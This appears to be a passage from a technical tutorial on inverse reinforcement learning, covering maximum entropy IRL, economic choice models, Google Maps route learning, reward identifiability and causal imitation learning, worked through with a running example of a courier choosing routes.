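An equivalent way to find the weights is to maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded choices. With β absorbed into the weights θ, the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to increase the likelihood, is

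∇ log L(θ) = observed feature counts − predicted feature counts.

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the counts match, as the entropy version requires. The algorithm is:

1. Add up the features in the demonstrations and choose starting weights.
2. Working backwards from later states to earlier ones, solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights. This gives a policy.
3. Working forwards from the starting states, compute the feature counts that this policy would produce.
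4. Add to each weight a small multiple of its observed count minus its predicted count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counts match.

For the courier, suppose the starting weights are −0.347 per minute and −1.386 per use of the path, so c = 4. The model then predicts 50 road trips at the 4-minute detour and 20 at the 8-minute detour. Its predictions total 130 uses of the path and 360 extra minutes of walking, while the records show 70 uses and 720 minutes. Step 4 therefore makes the path's weight more negative and the minutes' weight less negative. The weights eventually settle at −0.347 and −2.77, which gives c = 8, and the predictions match the records.

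If the agent treats grass and darkness as separate features, the two have the same count on every trip, so every update changes their weights by the same amount. The division of the 8 minutes between them then depends only on the starting weights.

Because the model gives every action some probability, a few odd choices do not rule out a reward that fits the rest. Ziebart and colleagues used the 2008 version to learn Pittsburgh taxi drivers' route preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS data.

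### The same model in economics

Economists had already reached these equations from the random-utility models of McFadden and Rust. In these models the person makes no mistakes, but the observer can't see part of each option's reward, a term called ε. If the ε terms are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/β, the person's choices follow exactly the noisy-rationality probabilities from the observer's point of view. The expected value of the best option is then the same smoothed maximum. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes this model, known as dynamic discrete choice, as mathematically the same as maximum entropy IRL.

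These approaches differ in how they explain the 20 trips on which the road added only 4 minutes and the courier still took the path. Economists attribute those trips to tastes or circumstances that the observer doesn't see, such as a full moon. Bayesian IRL treats them as mistakes. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy to the objective, as if the courier liked variety for its own sake. Rawat and Rust, both economists, see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their choices. They also cite a model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which the same formula arises because learning about the options takes effort.

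These explanations predict the same choices, but an agent that wants to help her should act differently depending on which is correct. For trips with a 4-minute detour, the table shows how much better or worse off she would be, in minutes per trip, than if she always took the road.

| Why she sometimes takes the path | She chooses for herself | The agent picks the path at random on 20% of trips |
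|---|---|---|
| Tastes that the agent can't see | +0.64 | −0.80 |
| Mistakes | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| A liking for variety | +0.64 | +0.64 |

The 0.64 is the soft value minus the value of the road, and the 0.80 is 20% of the 4 minutes she loses by a mistake. If the path trips are mistakes, the agent should always send her by road. If they reflect tastes the agent can't observe, it should let her choose. If she likes variety, it can choose for her as long as it sometimes picks the path. The agent can't tell which explanation is right from more records of the same kind.

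### Larger problems

Both fields also faced the same computational problem. Steps 2 and 3 solve the decision problem again after every change in the weights, and they require a transition model. Rust's algorithm for estimating his model has the same structure, with one loop inside another, and the computation in its inner loop grows with the cube of the number of states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided solving the problem for every candidate reward by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to work out the values. Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) avoided the inner loop in a different way and made estimation up to a thousand times faster.

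Listing every state is impossible in problems involving images or robot control. Guided Cost Learning (2016) therefore replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and improved the policy only a little between reward updates, instead of solving for it completely each time.

Adversarial IRL, the method that got the damaged ant to crawl, trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the demonstrator. The other, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a particular form:

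D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

Once the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the discriminator does no better than chance, so D = ½ and f = log π(a | s). The h terms are meant to absorb the effect of future rewards, leaving g as a reward that the agent can use elsewhere. Rawat and Rust note that this split is guaranteed only if the reward depends on the state alone and the outcome of each action is certain, and that economic data rarely meet either condition. They describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang instead assumed that stopping, which readers can always do, has a reward of zero. This was enough to separate the reward of reading an episode from the anticipation of later ones.

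Several estimators from 2025 are "model-free", meaning that they learn directly from recorded transitions without an explicit transition model. They also don't need an adversary. Adusumilli and Eckardt combined Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, which updates a state's value using the value of the next state. GLADIUS, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, trains one network to estimate the action-values and another to estimate the expected value of the next state. It then computes the reward by discounting the second estimate and subtracting it from the first.

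*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* breaks the problem into two routine tasks. A classifier learns to predict the demonstrator's actions, and a regression then estimates the action-values. The analyst computes the reward from these results after fixing a reference level in each state, such as the average reward of the actions there. In the paper's experiments, the method remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

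Rawat and Rust stress that model-free methods, which avoid a transition model, still assume that people's beliefs satisfy rational expectations. Premise 4 also still requires a transition model for any changed environment.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Google Maps model mentioned earlier. The states in its MDP are 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. The team trained the model on two weeks of trips that people made while using the app's navigation.

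For route planning, learning a reward is more practical than learning a policy. The agent can compute the reward of every segment once, store it, and then use a fast search to find the best route to any destination. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every route and take the destination into account each time.

Their algorithm also includes the methods above as special cases. It assumes that a driver is noisily rational for the next H turns and then follows the single best route. With H = 0 it becomes a margin method, with H = 1 it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing every nearby option but only approximating further ahead.

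The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is the relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Exact matches rose from about 43% to 50% for driving worldwide, and from about 45% to 56% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team tested in nine metropolitan areas.

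The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. The new one was only 0.4% better than the next-best IRL method for driving and 0.2% better for two-wheelers. The form of the reward mattered much more, as the results for driving in the nine test areas show:

| Reward used for driving | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
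| A separate parameter for each road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate parameters | 50.3% |

The separate parameters account for almost all of the full model's 360 million. Some of them correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a popular route as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. Such corrections improve recommendations on existing roads, but a parameter for one segment provides no information about a new road. Premise 2 relied on a small number of features whose weights stay the same everywhere. Models trained on one region also did worse in others, which suggests that preferences vary by region.

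An exact match shows that the model predicted the route someone took, not that the route was best for them. The app was giving directions during these trips, so some of the matches may reflect its earlier recommendations. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they filtered out poor routes, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

### Comparisons as one-step choices

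If a person chooses between just two options and nothing follows from the choice, there is no future value to calculate, and noisy rationality reduces to

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

with β absorbed into the rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. It is the formula for the courier's odds with A as the road and B as the path.

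Developers of language models commonly use this choice model to learn a reward from human judgements. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network learns to score answers so that the choice model gives these picks the highest possible probability, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, A's score should be higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.386, the same difference as between the courier's routes at a 4-minute detour. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, the choice model predicts that they will prefer A to C about 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1). A developer can check this prediction, as with the courier's 6-minute detour.

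The Bradley–Terry model treats an entire answer as one action, although a language model writes it one token at a time. A comparison therefore shows which answer someone preferred but not which sentence led them to prefer it.

A person's written answer can also serve as a demonstration, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. Language models already learn to copy such text, and the copied policy provides a reward of sorts. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under that policy, and future rewards are ignored, the noisy-rationality formula reproduces the behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that this reward is also enough to compare policies correctly in the original environment, provided that the model of behaviour is right. Predicting what the person would choose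 once the environment changes requires more than this reward.

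## Different rewards that explain the same behaviour

More records would make the estimates in the last section more precise, but some uncertainty about the courier's reward would remain however many the agent had. Cao and colleagues proved that the agent couldn't work out her reward even if it had watched her for long enough to know the exact probability of each of her actions in every state. This is true even when she is noisily rational, the agent knows β and her discount factor, and both of them know what each action causes.

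With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function consists of 30 numbers, but her policy supplies only 20 independent ones, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one unknown per state. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the assumptions made, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a set.

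### Potential shaping

A simple recipe produces other rewards that fit. Give each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The new reward subtracts h(s) when the courier leaves a state s and adds γh(s′) when she arrives in the next state, s′. When she leaves s′, it subtracts h(s′), which discounting reduces to γh(s′), so the two terms cancel. If the potential is 0 where the trip ends, only the subtraction for her starting state remains, and it is the same whichever route she takes.

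Every action-value in a state therefore falls by the same amount:

Q_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s).

Noisy rationality depends only on the differences between action-values, so her choice probabilities stay the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this change, known as potential shaping, also preserves the best policies of a perfectly rational person. Cao and colleagues proved the converse for a noisily rational one. In a given environment, every reward that explains her policy has the form

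r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The agent can choose any values for v, and v will be her value function under the resulting reward. Her behaviour therefore determines the reward except for how much future reward she expects from each state.

If she were perfectly rational, even more rewards would fit, because her choices would show which action is best but not by how much. The noise in her behaviour helps the agent infer how much better one action is than another.

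### A reward that only copies

Setting v to zero everywhere leaves r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s), the log-policy reward, which is the kind of reward that a language model's copied policy provides. At β = 0.347, an action the courier takes 80% of the time has a reward of −0.64, and one she takes 20% of the time has a reward of −4.64. The soft value of every state is then zero, so under this reward she takes a turning only because she likes that turning, regardless of where it leads.

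This calculation does not depend on where the actions lead, so the values stay at zero under any transition model. A noisily rational planner that uses the log-policy reward will therefore repeat her old policy in every environment. Planning with this reward is equivalent to behavioural cloning and has no advantage over copying her policy directly.

### The locked gate

Suppose that the courier reaches a junction where the left turning leads to a field and the right turning to a road. Both end at the customer's door. Taking a turning costs her nothing, crossing the field costs 8 and walking along the road costs 4. Let γ = 1, so that later costs count in full. Now give the field a potential of −8, the road −4, and the junction and the door 0. The resulting shaped copy charges her at the junction for everything that lies ahead:

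| | True reward | Shaped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | −8 |
| Turning right | 0 | −4 |
| Crossing the field | −8 | 0 |
| Walking along the road | −4 | 0 |
| **Left turning in total, gate open** | −8 | −8 |
| **Right turning in total, gate open** | −4 | −4 |
| **Left turning in total, gate locked** | −4 | −8 |
| **Right turning in total, gate locked** | −4 | −4 |

While the gate to the field is open, both rewards predict that she turns right 80% of the time at β = 0.347. After a farmer locks the gate, the left turning leads round onto the road, so she no longer has any reason to prefer either turning, but the copy still scores the right turning 4 higher. If roadworks then made the right turning 3 minutes longer, an agent that used the copy would still send her that way and waste 3 minutes of her time.

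The copy goes wrong because it penalises the turning for where it used to lead. One possible repair is to let the reward also depend on where an action leads, with a penalty of 8 for arriving in the field and 4 for arriving on the road. Shaping of this kind would handle the locked gate correctly. But while the gate was open, the left turning never led to the road, so the records contain no evidence about the reward for taking the left turning and arriving on the road. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the rewards of impossible transitions can change arbitrarily without affecting the expected reward of any action.

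### Assuming that one action's reward is known

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as doing nothing. Suppose the courier can end her trip at any point by handing her parcel to a colleague, and the agent knows that the reward for this is always −6. Shaping would change that reward too. In the field, the reward for a handover in the copy would have to be −6 + 8 = +2, which the agent knows is wrong.

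Her behaviour then provides the missing information, because how often she hands over in the field depends on how bad the rest of the trip is. At β = 0.347, she hands over two times in three if crossing the field has a reward of −8, but only one time in nine if the reward is 0.

This works only if the assumed reward is correct everywhere. Suppose a handover in the field actually lowers her reward by 10, because she has to wait for the colleague to walk out to her. The agent, still assuming 6, would infer that crossing the field lowers her reward by only 4 and that turning left lowers it by another 4. When the farmer locked the gate, the agent would again prefer the right-hand turning by 4, the same mistake as before.

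Setting the reward of doing nothing to zero is sometimes just a convention, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that this choice can change predictions for new transition probabilities or discount factors. A second source of data can replace the assumption. One of the paper's simulations, with 20 actions, combined records of choices with a separate sample that showed how well people did on average in each state but not which actions they took. With 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the mean squared error of the inferred reward was 53% lower than when the same method relied on knowing the reward of one action.

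### Assuming that only states matter

Fu and colleagues got the damaged ant to crawl by requiring the reward to depend only on the state. This assumption rules out the shaped copy of the courier's reward, because that copy subtracts 8 for one turning and 4 for the other at the same junction.

Cao and colleagues found the condition in Fu's proof imprecise and replaced it with an exact one. Two states count as linked if she can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When every action has only one possible outcome, the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

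The courier's junction fails this test. The field and the road are linked, but she can reach them only from the junction, and the junction leads nowhere else. The agent could add 6 to the penalty for each and give her a reward of 6 for being at the junction, and it would predict the same choices. It would still correctly judge the turnings equally good once the gate is locked. But suppose a cab starts running from the junction to the customer's door, with a known penalty of 6. The road's true penalty is 4, so the cab is 2 worse. The altered reward gives the road a penalty of 10, so the agent would send her by cab.

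The assumption that only states matter to the driver can also be false, for instance if she dislikes the act of turning left across traffic. Records of her driving sometimes show this, because many policies cannot be explained by any reward that depends only on the state.

### Watching in a second environment

The agent could instead watch what the courier does after the farmer locks the gate. She would take each turning half the time, while the copy predicts she would turn right on 80% of trips. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors in one environment, can determine the reward up to a constant if the two differ enough.

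*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether an agent's policies in two environments are enough to determine its reward. With S states, there are 2S unknowns, the value of each state in each environment. Because both policies must come from the same reward, each action in each state gives one linear equation. The policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2S − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also met this condition when random steps replaced 40% of the moves in one environment and 20% in the other.

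Passing the test is not always enough in practice, because the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities and small errors can change the rank of a matrix. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors can also produce large errors in the reward.

The method assumes that the courier's reward is the same in both environments (premise 2) and that she knows about the change. If she hasn't heard about the gate, she will keep turning right on 80% of trips, as the copy predicts. The agent would then wrongly conclude that she dislikes the left turning itself.

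A deadline can provide the same kind of evidence as a second environment, because people choose differently as it approaches. Suppose the courier's shift ends at a fixed time and the agent knows what each finishing position is worth to her. Her last choice shows how the immediate rewards of the available actions compare, since she has no later choices to consider. Her earlier choices then show how the states compare. Cao and colleagues proved that these choices determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time, she can reach every state, and her actions vary enough in where they take her.

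### Preferences that no choice reveals

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the agent sees. For example, the courier has no effect on whether it rains, so the agent could add any constant to the reward of every action on rainy days and still predict the same choices. Rolland and colleagues proved that when the state includes a variable that changes on its own, like the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward.

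The agent can still learn that rain makes her avoid grass, because that affects her route, but it can't learn how much she would give up for a dry day. This doesn't matter if the agent only plans routes, but it does if the agent can move her shift to another day.

Limiting the reward to a few known features can solve this problem. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. When the reward could take any form, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), behaviour in two environments determined the weights exactly.

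The agent needs the right list of features for this, and the features must vary separately. In the courier's records, grass and darkness do not vary separately.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An agent often has no need for the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues compare what the data leave open with what a particular use can tolerate. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be the result that someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy in some environment. If R\* is the true reward, the ambiguity is harmless for that use when

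f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)

for every other reward R′. Records from before the farmer locked the gate are therefore good enough for planning with the gate open, but not with it locked.

The same comparison helps in choosing what data to collect. If the agent asked the courier to compare two complete trips from the junction, it would learn nothing new, because both rewards give the trips the same totals, −8 and −4. If it asked whether she would rather cross the field or walk along the road, her answer would be evidence against the copy, which scores both at 0. Skalse and colleagues also show that if an intermediate result, such as a set of action-values, is too ambiguous for a use, everything computed from it alone is too ambiguous for that use as well, so a better planning algorithm can't make up for the missing information.

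Predictions about a changed environment are what economists call counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) lists several studies of when data determine them in dynamic discrete choice, among them one by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues from 2021. Some counterfactuals have a unique answer even though the reward does not, and the courier's junction has examples of both kinds:

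- **A toll that costs her 3 on the road.** The toll adds the same amount to every candidate reward. The true reward and the copy both predict that she will now turn right on 59% of trips.
- **A barrier across the left turning.** This removes one action and leaves the effects of the others unchanged, so every candidate agrees about what she will do next.
- **A gate that sends the left turning onto the road.** This changes where an action leads, and the candidates disagree.
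- **Mud that doubles the cost of crossing the field.** The true cost rises from 8 to 16, but twice the copy's cost of 0 is still 0, so the candidates disagree here too.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether observing a demonstrator in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third with different transition probabilities. It is enough if and only if observing the demonstrator in the third environment as well would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They applied the test to a grid world in which a random wind pushes the walker one square at each step. The wind changes on its own, so the reward is not identifiable. But after observing four demonstrators, each under a different mix of winds, they could train an optimal policy for new mixes, and observing more demonstrators did not help. In the investment model, observing two firms with productivity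 shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6.

The test requires the transition model of the new environment, so the agent still depends on premise 4. Unless it knows where the left turning leads, it can't calculate whether its data cover a locked gate.

### How far wrong the agent could be

Skalse and colleagues' condition is either met or not, even if the candidates disagree only slightly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the size of the disagreement. They write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits and treat it as the true one. They propose considering the whole set, which they call the feasible set, and choosing the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. This worst-case rule is one of several possible rules for acting under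 this kind of uncertainty.

At the locked gate, the agent may need to work out how much better the right turning is for the courier than the left. Suppose she has told it that the field route used to cost her 8 in total and the road route 4, and it assumes that no part of a trip has a negative cost. If turning left costs x and turning right costs y, then crossing the field costs 8 − x and taking the road costs 4 − y. With the gate locked, the left turning costs x + 4 − y in total and the right turning costs 4, so the right turning is better by x − y. Since x can be anything from 0 to 8 and y from 0 to 4, this difference can be anything from −4 to 8.

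The agent should answer with the midpoint, 2, which is wrong by at most 6. If it chose a reward from the set arbitrarily, its answer could be wrong by as much as 12. The correct answer is 0.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for any two policies, using demonstrations and comparisons as evidence. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value that the evidence allows, M and m, and reports (M + m)/2 as its answer and (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error. With finite data, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the actual error is no more than

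(M − m)/2 + ε,

and that the algorithm's own estimate of the largest possible error is correct to within ε. The amount of data sufficient for this grows with 1/ε² and with the fifth power of the number of steps in a trip, so trips twice as long need up to about 32 times as many records. The proof also requires that at least one reward satisfies every piece of evidence with some margin to spare.

They illustrated the method with a simulated person, Alice, who likes passing some objects on a three-lane road more than others. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in value between two ways of driving could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimated it at 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. This was close to the correct value of 0.39, but the range includes zero, so the feedback did not show which way of driving Alice preferred. For simplicity, the experiment used exact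 policies and transition probabilities instead of estimates.

The method can also report a single reward, the best compromise between the candidates. This reward may lie outside the feasible set, which means the evidence rules it out.

Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. The agent builds that set from a model of the courier's behaviour. If the model is wrong about how she makes mistakes, the agent can exclude her true reward and still report a small error.

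## Choices that depend on things the agent cannot see

The methods so far assume that the agent's records include everything the courier considered when she chose, but often they won't. A factor missing from the records is a hidden confounder if it affects both her choice and how the trip goes. This is a different problem from causal confusion, in which a model has all the relevant inputs but relies on the wrong one, such as the dashboard light.

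### Wet days and dry days

Suppose the courier doesn't mind the path itself and only wants to save time. The path is the quickest way on dry days. Compared with that, the path takes 12 minutes longer on wet days, when it is muddy, and the road takes 4 minutes longer in any weather. Half the days are wet. She looks out of the window before she leaves, so she takes the path on dry days and the road on wet ones. The records give her route and her time but not the weather.

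In the records the path always costs 0, because she never took it on a wet day. If the agent made her take it every day, half her trips would cost 12, so the average cost under do(path) is 6. The road costs 4 both in the records and under intervention.

| Who chooses, and how | Route | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that trusts the recorded costs | Always the path | 6 |
| Agent that copies how often she took each route | Each route half the time, at random | 5 |
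| Agent that uses the costs under intervention | Always the road | 4 |
| The courier | Path on dry days, road on wet days | 2 |

No rule that ignores the weather can average less than 4, so the agent can't match her however well it plans. It can't work out the 6 from the records either, because even with the weather added they would contain no wet trip by the path.

Inferring a reward from these records also goes wrong. The agent sees a path that adds no delay, a road that adds 4 minutes, and a courier who takes each half the time. If it assumes noisy rationality, it must conclude that she dislikes the path by the equivalent of 4 minutes, unless she is choosing at random. If it then learns from a trial that the path really adds 6 minutes on average, it scores the path at −10 and sends her by a road that adds 9, because it has counted the mud twice, once as lost time and once as distaste.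 So a single missing variable can break both premise 3, because the agent mistakes her knowledge for a preference, and premise 4, because the agent is wrong about the path's delay.

### When copying is good enough

In some cases hidden information does no harm. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, found the exact condition. They start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences. The demonstrator's performance is imitable if the agent can compute, from the records alone, a policy π that satisfies

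P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every causal model that fits the diagram. Here y is the reward, which the agent never observes. The equation requires the agent's rewards to have the same distribution as the demonstrator's.

To test for this, Zhang and colleagues adapted a standard tool of causal inference, the back-door criterion:

1. List the variables that the agent will be able to see when it acts, apart from any that its action influences.
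2. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action.
3. Look for a set Z of the listed variables that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

Comparing only cases in which a common cause has the same value blocks the path through that cause. A path through a common effect is already blocked, but comparing only cases in which the effect has the same value opens it.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the demonstrator's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The agent can then copy P(x | z), the demonstrator's action probabilities given the variables in Z. In the courier's diagram, the weather influences both her route and her time. After step 2, one path remains, from the route back to the weather and on to the time, and only the weather can block it. If the records included the weather and the agent could see it too, the agent could copy her perfectly.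 It would not need to know how much the mud slows her, because it would never send her through it.

The hidden variable matters only if it affects the reward as well as the action. If the town paved the path and the courier still avoided it on wet days out of habit, the agent could do exactly as well as she does by taking each route as often as she does.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simple version with yes-or-no variables, the drivers always earn a reward of 1, while a policy that accelerates exactly as often as they do in every recorded situation earns 0.5 on average. More footage of the same kind would not help, because the policy already matches the drivers' behaviour perfectly given the recorded variables.

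The criterion uses only the diagram, so it can be too strict. Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the records sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone can't guarantee it. Knowing more about the demonstrator can also help. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver who follows a speed limit that the agent can't see. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect her speed, so the agent can copy her then. Similarly, if the courier always takes the road when she has a heavy parcel, the agent can copy her on those days without knowing the weather.

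To match the demonstrator overall, however, the agent must be able to do so in every context, including light traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues also found that facts of this kind make deciding whether imitation is possible NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large diagrams. Without such facts, the agent needs to check only one set, which contains every visible variable that directly or indirectly influences the action or the reward.

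### When an extra input does harm

Giving the agent every variable in the records can make things worse, as in an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026).

A robot has to reach a goal by one of two routes. The sheltered route works 75% of the time, and the exposed one works only when there is no wind. During the demonstrations there is no wind 75% of the time, so the two routes work equally often. The demonstrator can't detect the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The agent can't see which way the demonstrator is facing. It has a compass instead, which points the wrong way whenever the wind blows.

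In the demonstrations the compass predicts the route fairly well, so an agent that tries to predict the demonstrator as accurately as possible will follow the compass. This agent succeeds 69% of the time in the original conditions, not far below the demonstrator's 75%. But if the wind blows 75% of the time, the agent's success rate falls to 40%, against 58% for the demonstrator. Whenever the wind blows, the agent takes the exposed route two times in three, and it always fails on that route. An agent that ignored the compass and took the sheltered route at random two times in three would match the demonstrator's success rate however often the wind blew.

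The robot's direction and the wind both affect the compass reading. Among occasions with the same reading, direction and wind are correlated, although they are otherwise unrelated. The back-door criterion therefore excludes the compass. Tagor and colleagues also proved that an agent can't fix the problem by weighting some recorded situations more than others, because following the compass gives the best prediction in all of them.

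### Sequences of choices

In 2021 Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the criterion to sequences of actions. As Tagor and colleagues set it out, the agent chooses a set of visible variables for each action and then checks every action in turn:

1. Delete the arrows into all later actions, and replace them with arrows from the variables that the agent will use for those actions. This is because the agent, not the demonstrator, will be making the later choices.
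2. Check whether the current action can still influence the final reward. If it can't, it passes.
3. Otherwise, delete the arrows out of the current action. It passes if its own set of variables blocks every remaining path between it and the reward.

If every action passes, the agent can copy the demonstrator's probabilities at each step, given that step's variables. Step 2 covers choices that matter only because of what the demonstrator does later. Suppose the courier writes a note about the weather each morning and reads it before she picks a route. If the agent picks routes without reading notes, the content of its notes doesn't matter.

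### How inverse reinforcement learning enters

An agent with the right inputs can still fail at long tasks, because each small error takes it further from the situations in the demonstrations. In Tagor and colleagues' simulations, an ant that used valid inputs to imitate the demonstrator's actions reached 89% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium-sized maze but only 71% in a large one.

Kangrui Ruan and colleagues (2023) therefore applied the back-door criterion to IRL. Their method resembles adversarial IRL, but the policy and the discriminator receive only the variables that satisfy the criterion. The discriminator provides a learned reward that is high when the agent's behaviour over the whole task looks like the demonstrator's.

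This reward helps the agent copy the demonstrator, but it describes what the demonstrator wants poorly. A reward that depends only on visible variables can't represent that the courier likes the path only when it is dry. In 2024 Ruan's group considered cases where the data only narrow the answer to a range. Tagor and colleagues report that prior assumptions about the reward can shrink this range and can even let the agent outperform the demonstrator.

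Ioana Bica and colleagues (2021) wanted the reward itself, to explain people's decisions. They express it as a trade-off between counterfactual outcomes, which are what would happen, given the history so far, if the person took each available action. For the courier, the agent would estimate how many minutes she would lose and how wet her shoes would get on each route, then infer how many minutes dry shoes are worth to her. Because the weights in this trade-off apply to the effects of her actions, the agent would not count the mud twice.

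The difficulty is estimating the outcomes of actions she didn't take. The wet-day records meet neither of the usual conditions for this, because they omit the weather and include no wet trips by the path.

### Earlier events as instruments

Sometimes a person's recorded actions also contain noise that nobody saw at the time. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, address both kinds of hidden variable together. In their example, an airline's staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data don't include. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin, then change the final price. The recorded action is

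aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + nₜ,

where sₜ is the visible state, uₜ is what only the staff know, and nₜ is the noise.

Suppose fuel is expensive for three days. Prices rise, so sales fall. The records then show high prices on days that follow weak sales, so a model that copies the recorded prices learns to raise prices when sales are weak, although the staff never meant to do this.

Economists deal with such problems by using an instrumental variable. This is a variable that helps to predict the cause (here, recent sales), is independent of the noise, and affects the outcome (here, the price) only through that cause. Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of the same record as the instrument. If noise on days at least k days apart is independent, the history up to k days ago can't reflect today's noise, but it still helps to predict recent sales. The agent looks for a policy π_h, based on the history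 hₜ, that satisfies

E[ aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ ] = 0.

So the policy's errors must average zero for any history ending k days ago. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to continue a history by k steps. It then trains the policy on these generated histories and actions instead of the real ones, which removes the correlation with the noise.

Shao and colleagues tested this on a simulation of ticket pricing and on three simulated robots. The robots had to move at a changing target speed that only the demonstrator knew, while noise like gusts of wind disturbed them. Each agent learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. In the pricing task, two forms of ordinary copying, including one that could use the history, scored little better than a random policy. An older instrumental method removed the noise but could not infer what the demonstrator knew. DML-IL scored highest in all four tasks. Its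 advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer and had almost disappeared in the pricing task at k = 20.

They also proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the demonstrator over T steps:

loss ≤ T² (c e ν + 2δ).

Here e is the policy's error in the equation above, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c depends on the noise. The last term, δ, measures how much of the demonstrator's private knowledge the agent can't infer from the history, and better training does not reduce it. If the courier makes one trip a day and each day's weather is independent of the last, the agent can't infer anything about today's weather from the history, but if wet spells last a week, yesterday's muddy boots are useful evidence. Yesterday's route is also evidence, but only if the courier chose it, because the agent's own choices don't depend on the weather.

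### Longer tasks

Tagor and colleagues adapted two recent imitation methods to hidden confounding. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to every step from the demonstrations and 0 to every step the agent takes, then trains the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can increase its reward only by returning to situations the demonstrator visited and acting as the demonstrator did there. Causal IQ-Learn estimates action-values that fit the demonstrations, then computes the reward they imply, Q(z, x) − γV(z′).

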